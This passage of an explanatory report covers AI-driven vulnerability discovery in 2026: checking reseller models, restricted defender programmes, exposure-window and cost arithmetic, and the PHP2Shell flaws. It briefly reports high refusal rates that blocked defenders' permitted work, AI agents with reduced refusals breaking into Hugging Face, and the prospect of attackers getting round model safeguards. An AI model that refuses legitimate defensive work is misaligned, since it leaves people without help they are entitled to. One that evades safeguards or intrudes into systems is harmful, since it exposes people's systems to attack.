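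A trusted copy is harder to get for closed models. A reseller's customer can use the official API as the trusted copy, as both recent audits did. Customers barred by the provider can't do this, and those who can use the official API have less need of a reseller. Someone who buys directly from OpenAI can compare the API's answers only with its earlier ones, so the test can reveal a change but can't confirm which model is running.

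The test can't verify the bill either, because it compares only the text that the customer receives. At $40 per million tokens, an answer that takes 500 visible tokens and 5,000 hidden ones costs 22 cents. If the provider reported 6,000 hidden tokens instead, the customer would pay 26 cents, or 18% more, for the same answer.

### What only the provider can prove

Some of the 30 defences that need the provider's cooperation are still impractical. One system produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated an answer, but Zhou and colleagues report that it has been demonstrated only on models with up to 13 billion parameters, and a proof can take almost 15 minutes. Another checks the count of hidden tokens and detected up to 94.7% of false counts in tests, but it can't confirm that the contracted model produced those tokens.

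Protected hardware is closer to everyday use. On NVIDIA's Hopper chips, it slows most requests by less than 7%. But customers can't switch it on themselves, and they can check what is running only if the provider lets them. Providers have little commercial reason to allow this while customers can't tell honest services from dishonest ones. Zhang and colleagues see the same problem in the shadow market, which they compare to Akerlof's market for used cars.

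Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU's AI Act, and none yet requires that customers be able to verify which model answered or how many tokens it used. A large customer could ask for such checks in its contract, and a small one can at least buy directly from the provider, so it has to trust one company instead of two.

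## Does restricting the strongest models protect defenders?

When a new model is unusually good at finding security flaws, its provider may offer it first to vetted defenders, hoping they can fix important software before attackers get similar ability from a reseller, a rival provider or a freely downloadable model. So far this seems to have helped these defenders, along with everyone who uses their software and installs the fixes in time. It does much less for a small firm that has to maintain its own code.

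### Why old software needs new scans

A program can become easier to attack without any change to its code, because a new model may find flaws that people and earlier models missed. *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026) describes how the security firm Calif used frontier models to find the flaw in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Human auditors had spent two months on PHP's code in 2024, though *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (The PHP Foundation, 2025) explains that a limited budget made them concentrate on the most critical parts. A scan that finds nothing shows only that one model, used in one way, found no flaws, so defenders have to scan the same code again when a much better model appears.

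The exposure window is the time during which attackers can exploit a flaw that the defender hasn't yet repaired:

exposure window = day the defender installs the patch − day attackers gain the ability to find and use the flaw

If the result is zero or less, the defender finished in time. Suppose every defender needs 100 days to scan its code, check the results, and write and install the patches. A provider gives selected partners a new model on day 0, and attackers can download an equally good one on day 120. The last column shows what happens if attackers get the restricted model on day 30 instead.

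| Defender | Gets the model | Finishes patching | Exposed if attackers wait until day 120 | Exposed if attackers get in on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected partner | Day 0 | Day 100 | Not exposed | 70 days |
| Firm admitted later | Day 60 | Day 160 | 40 days | 130 days |
| Firm that waits for the open model | Day 120 | Day 220 | 100 days | 190 days |

If the provider had sold the model to everyone on day 0, including attackers, all three would have been exposed for 100 days. So restriction leaves nobody worse off as long as it keeps attackers out. If it fails early, the partner still does better than under open sale, but the other two do worse, because attackers have the model and those two don't.

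Attackers can also learn how to exploit a flaw from its patch, since anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. In July 2026, the website software WordPress released an emergency patch, and attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*. Releasing a patch can therefore leave users who haven't installed it in more danger than before.

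### Three restricted programmes

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco among the launch partners. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join after meeting its security requirements. They come from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

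The first partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within about two months. According to WaveSpeed, which sells access to AI models, Mythos Preview costs $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to cover participants' use and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, began in May and has two levels. Daybreak Blue offers general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red is for specialised work that needs a more permissive model. OpenAI judges applications by the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others. It allows only authorised defensive work, and its ordinary usage policies still apply. Security companies can also apply to build OpenAI's models into their own products,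 so a small firm may benefit as a customer of Cloudflare or Cisco without joining Daybreak.

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had struggled with high refusal rates on frontier models, the problem that led Hugging Face to use an open model in July. According to The Hacker News (2026), GPT-5.6-Cyber found a flaw in the Chrome browser that Google patched in mid-July, three critical flaws in a popular database, and over 400 in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system. The kernel flaws could let an attacker who already has limited access to a computer gain more control of it.

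In July, Google DeepMind (2026) ran a limited pilot of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners, and presented the model as a cheaper alternative to large cybersecurity models. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* then announced the Fairwind Program, which combines a newer version, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, with CodeMender, an agent that finds flaws and writes patches. The program is open to selected Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security companies. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says that Google checks applicants and restricts some tasks that could be used for attack as well as defence. ThreatCluster, a security news service, reports more than 650 partners.

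The three programmes differ in whom they favour. Anthropic chose organisations mainly for how many people depend on their code, while Google's offer to businesses goes to firms that already buy its cloud services. This arrangement is convenient for Google and its customers, but it gives those firms another reason to stay with Google's cloud.

### What it costs to keep up

Park (2026), in *OpenAI’s Daybreak Cyber Makes Offensive AI a Premium Product Category*, reports that OpenAI charges 2.5 times the ordinary price for its cybersecurity model. At the same premium, GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, would cost $20 and $100. A scan that used 200 million input tokens, enough to read a million lines of code about 20 times, and 20 million output tokens would then cost 200 × $20 + 20 × $100 = $6,000. A firm that ran the scan for each of four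 model releases a year would pay $24,000 annually.

People's time usually costs more. The table assumes each scan produces 50 reports, 20 of which are real flaws, and an engineer's time costs $100 an hour.

| | One scan | Four scans a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| Checking 50 reports, 4 hours each | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Fixing and testing 20 flaws, 20 hours each | $40,000 | $160,000 |
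| Total | $66,000 | $264,000 |

The yearly total is probably too high, because later scans should find less. But tokens make up only 9% of the cost in these figures, so the model with the lowest token price isn't necessarily the cheapest to scan with. A model at half the price would save $3,000 a scan, while one that produced 20 fewer false reports would save $8,000.

Anthropic agrees that finding flaws is no longer the hard part, and says the bottleneck is checking, disclosing and patching them. Its first partners found 10,000 flaws, or about 200 per partner. If each repair takes 20 hours, that is 4,000 hours, or roughly two years' work for one engineer. Microsoft can easily take on that much work, but a volunteer who maintains a software library in the evenings can't. Many Glasswing partners now also use Mythos Preview to write patches, which should reduce the time, but somebody still has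 to check that each patch doesn't break anything.

Software companies are also changing their patch schedules. Pixee's *Oracle Quietly Admitted AI Broke Its Patch Calendar* reports that Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly security patches in May, citing AI discovery of flaws. If fixes are finished at random times, their average wait for the next release falls from about 45 days to 15. But Oracle's customers now have to test and install patches three times as often. The April release, before the change, contained 481 patches.

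### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The best public test of early access so far concerns two PHP flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could each let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that one flaw occurred when a request used up PHP's memory allowance at a particular moment. PHP could then leave incomplete internal data and later treat it as valid. An attack using this flaw worked with default settings on one common type of server.

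PHP's developers had seen signs of this problem in 2024, after the human audit. They suspected it might be exploitable but found no way to exploit it. Every repair they considered had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's extensions, and their security team needed consensus to choose one. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls "a structural failure". This changed when AI showed that the attack was possible.

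| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to the public |
| 30 July | Calif begins to audit PHP under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the memory problem |
| 24 August | The security company Wiz also reports it |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October | The flaws' identification numbers leak |
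| 21 October | PHP releases the patches |
| 19 November | SecurityWeek reports patches for seven more critical flaws |

Calif found a working attack in 12 days, but the repair took another 71. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the repair changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. During those ten weeks, the maintainers and their partners kept the flaws secret while they prepared the large web hosts. Near the end, the numbers leaked. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, another company, Chainguard, released software containing the fix ahead of time, and PHP responded by bringing its release forward.

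A site that installed the patch on 21 October had probably been exposed for between four and 104 days, and sites that patched later were exposed for longer. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that Calif found the flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the upper figure counts from 9 July, when Sol went on public sale. But ordinary customers got Sol with safeguards against this kind of work, so an attacker would have had to get round them or use another model. The lower figure counts from the attempt reported in InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

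In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) found no initial wave of mass attacks and gave much of the credit to the early preparation. Whittaker also thought defenders were lucky, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Some skilled attackers still had a head start, because they had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. The second explanation is quite plausible, since Wiz found the flaws independently.

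Kelly (2026) reports in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* that security agencies told operators to patch immediately or take their systems offline. Many sites shut down before the patches arrived, so the warning caused some loss of service. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The absence of mass attacks doesn't settle the question, since either good preparation or an exaggerated threat could explain it. An attack that worked on default settings was reason enough for urgency, but sites whose hosts had already protected them gained little from shutting down.

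PHP's experience supports the case for restricted access, although one scan by a powerful model wasn't enough. The foundation had arranged a scan with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it didn't make this repair its top priority until the August reports arrived. Sol may have found something Mythos had missed, or Calif's specialists may have known better where to look. Calif had recently hired Stefan Esser, a well-known expert on PHP security, so the model shouldn't get all the credit.

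*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the November release also addressed an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, so operators who had patched during the October emergency had to patch again four weeks later.

### Who gets a head start and who waits

The argument for restricting access is strongest for software like PHP. A few dozen maintainers can protect millions of websites, whose owners don't need access to any AI model. Anthropic chooses partners by how many people depend on their code, which follows the same reasoning.

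The lead was long enough to be useful. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The Zhipu model described earlier caught up after about five months, so Glasswing's first partners had until roughly early September. A repair as difficult as PHP's would have taken them about half of that time. The organisations that joined in June had about three months, barely enough to finish one such repair and have users install it.

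Defenders outside Glasswing benefited less. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cybersecurity tools, and the 200 or so in Glasswing were at most about one in a thousand of these. In early June, 9to5Mac (2026) reported that models like Mythos would reach all customers within weeks, and Fable 5 came out on 9 June. But Fable can fall back to an older model, so a small firm without verification may pay for Fable and still not get its help with a security scan.

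Most small firms use operating systems and web servers written by others, and can rely on others to patch them. But nobody else will scan the firms' own websites, internal tools and settings for flaws. A hospital's appointment system, written by a contractor who has since left, might have a serious flaw that no Glasswing partner would ever see but that an attacker with a good open model could find.

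Foreign defenders face an extra risk because another American order like the one in June could cut off Glasswing's partners abroad overnight. Unauthorised use of a restricted model is also more dangerous for foreign defenders than for the model's partners, as the last column of the exposure table shows.

Unequal protection isn't new in security. When WordPress patched its flaw on 17 July, customers of Searchlight Cyber, whose researcher had discovered it, had known about it for two days. Wordfence, another security company, gave its paying customers a protective firewall rule the same day and scheduled it for free users 30 days later (*wp2shell Aftermath*, 2026). Attacks started within 90 minutes, so 30 days was a very long wait. But WordPress also forced automatic updates on affected sites, which protected many owners whether or not they paid for security.

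PHP had no equivalent that worked everywhere. According to InfoQ, the largest PHP hosts had the fix or other protection ready, while other operators spent release day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell that it had worked. A provider could therefore do a lot for small firms by supporting automatic updates and protection at the web host, without giving every firm a powerful model.

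There is still a good case for admitting defenders faster. Every approved organisation adds some risk of a stolen key or a dishonest employee, but this must be weighed against the harm of leaving real defenders without help. Providers could set a date for wider access when they launch a restricted model, and bring it forward if open models catch up sooner than expected, since the restriction would then protect nobody.

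### Do the companies profit from the danger?

Critics can fairly object that AI companies sell protection against a danger their own products increase. Each stronger model gives defenders a reason to buy another scan. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) warns of increasingly autonomous attacks while introducing a product to counter them. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing Sol and a stronger unreleased model with reduced refusals.

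The companies can reply that rivals would soon have built similar models anyway. Zhipu's progress makes this believable. It is a good reason to help defenders early, but a weaker excuse for building stronger models as fast as possible, because every developer can say the same about the others. Giving up sales is a better sign of good faith. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale, and Axios reports that OpenAI delayed Astra after the model reached critical hacking ability in tests. Both companies got a lot of publicity from having models too dangerous to sell, but they could have earned money from those models in the meantime.

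They also give some help away. At Mythos Preview's price, the scan in the earlier example costs $7,500, so $100 million in credits would pay for about 13,000 scans. On the invented labour figures above, those scans would create $800 million of checking and repair work. The $4 million in donations would pay 20 engineers $200,000 each for a year. A dollar of credits also costs Anthropic less than a dollar of cash, because list prices include its margin.

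In February, Anthropic offered up to 10,000 open-source maintainers six free months of its $200-a-month Claude Max plan, worth $1,200 each. *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers* (Willison, 2026) lists the conditions, which include maintaining a project with at least 5,000 GitHub stars or a million monthly downloads. Maintainers of less popular but important projects could also apply. After six months, recipients would have to pay or lose access, so the offer is partly a long free trial.

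More AI can add to maintainers' work. Between July and October, PHP's security team published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities and went through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. If each took two hours, 100 such reports would take one person five working weeks. In Patch the Planet, OpenAI has security engineers review findings before they reach maintainers and help write and test the patches. Its new disclosure plan, which draws on the PHP case, also lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026).

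PHP's maintainers needed funding more than another free scan. The PHP Foundation (2026) used a grant from Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to set up a security team in May, three months before Calif's report. The foundation says that without its funding, several people couldn't have worked full time on the October repair.
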